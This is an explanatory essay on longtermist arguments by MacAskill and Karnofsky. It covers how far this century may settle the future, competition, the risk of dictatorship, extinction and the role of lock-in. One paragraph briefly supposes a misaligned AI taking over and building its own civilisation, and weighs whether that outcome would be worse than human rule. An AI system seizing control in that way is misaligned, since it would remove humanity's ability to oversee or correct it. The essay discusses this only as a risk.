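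MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future is equally likely to be excellent or worthless. Variance would fall by a third if events before 2100 moved the chance of an excellent future to either 79% or 21%. The other two-thirds would remain for later centuries, though each of them could account for less than this one.

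This figure measures only how much will be settled. MacAskill answers those who expect history to stay in flux by comparing it to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The players can't choose where the ball stops, and people may likewise have little say in how history settles.

Competition could settle the future in the same way. The spread of farming changed most human societies permanently, but the first people to plant crops could not have foreseen cities and kings. Groups that preferred to keep hunting often lost their land to more numerous farmers. If competition in space always favours the beings who work and fight hardest, it makes little difference whose descendants set out first. In that case, people could improve the outcome only by restraining competition.

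The obvious way to restrain competition is a world government or a very strong agreement between the major powers, but either would make permanent dictatorship easier. MacAskill considers dictatorship an especially bad outcome. People who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to defend his moral views against criticism. Keeping power dispersed is therefore one of the few ways to improve the distant future without predicting it in detail. But dispersed power also keeps competition going, and nobody has shown how much dispersal would be best.

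Most of these problems don't apply to extinction. It is permanent without error correction, loyal police or secure borders, and people can reduce the risk of it without knowing what their descendants will value.

MacAskill nevertheless doubts that extinction is a unique case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were one half, there would be a 25% chance that no civilisation replaced ours. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as humans would then value preventing extinction 75% less. These are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, and a quarter of an astronomical value is still astronomical. The estimates also concern whether any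 civilisation would exist here, since humanity would be gone in every case.

AI takeover is harder to classify because misaligned AI would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. To call that outcome bad for the distant future, people must judge that civilisation to be worse than one run by humans. MacAskill argues that anyone willing to make this judgement cannot consistently refuse to compare two human futures, such as one dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. That may be too strong, because people have good reason to think that an AI with arbitrary goals would care less about what they value than any human government would, but much weaker reasons for ranking two human governments over millions of years.

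| Outcome | Would it last? | What people now could do |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Reduce the risk |
| Permanent rule by one group | Only if it prevents every successful attack or rebellion | Keep power dispersed |
| Unrestrained competition | The pattern could, even if the competitors changed | Agree to limit it, at some risk of dictatorship |
| Protected dynamism | Only if the protections did | Design and establish the protections |

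### The argument without lock-in

Karnofsky argues that if lock-in were impossible but the rest of his argument were right, humans would still cease to be the main force in events, but billions of years of unpredictable history would follow. The roughly 33% chance that this century is the most important for humanity would not change, because it does not depend on what comes after the transition. The 17% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy depends on lasting stability and would fall to almost nothing.

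The stakes of the transition would also be smaller if later events gradually erased its effects. People who steered it well might then improve only the next few thousand years, which would make this century comparable in importance to the one in which farming began.

Even the case for preventing extinction would be weaker. Thorstad's doubts about later risk would also apply to an unpredictable civilisation, so the case would depend on some safeguard against catastrophe lasting while everything else changed. Preventing extinction would still benefit people alive today just as much.
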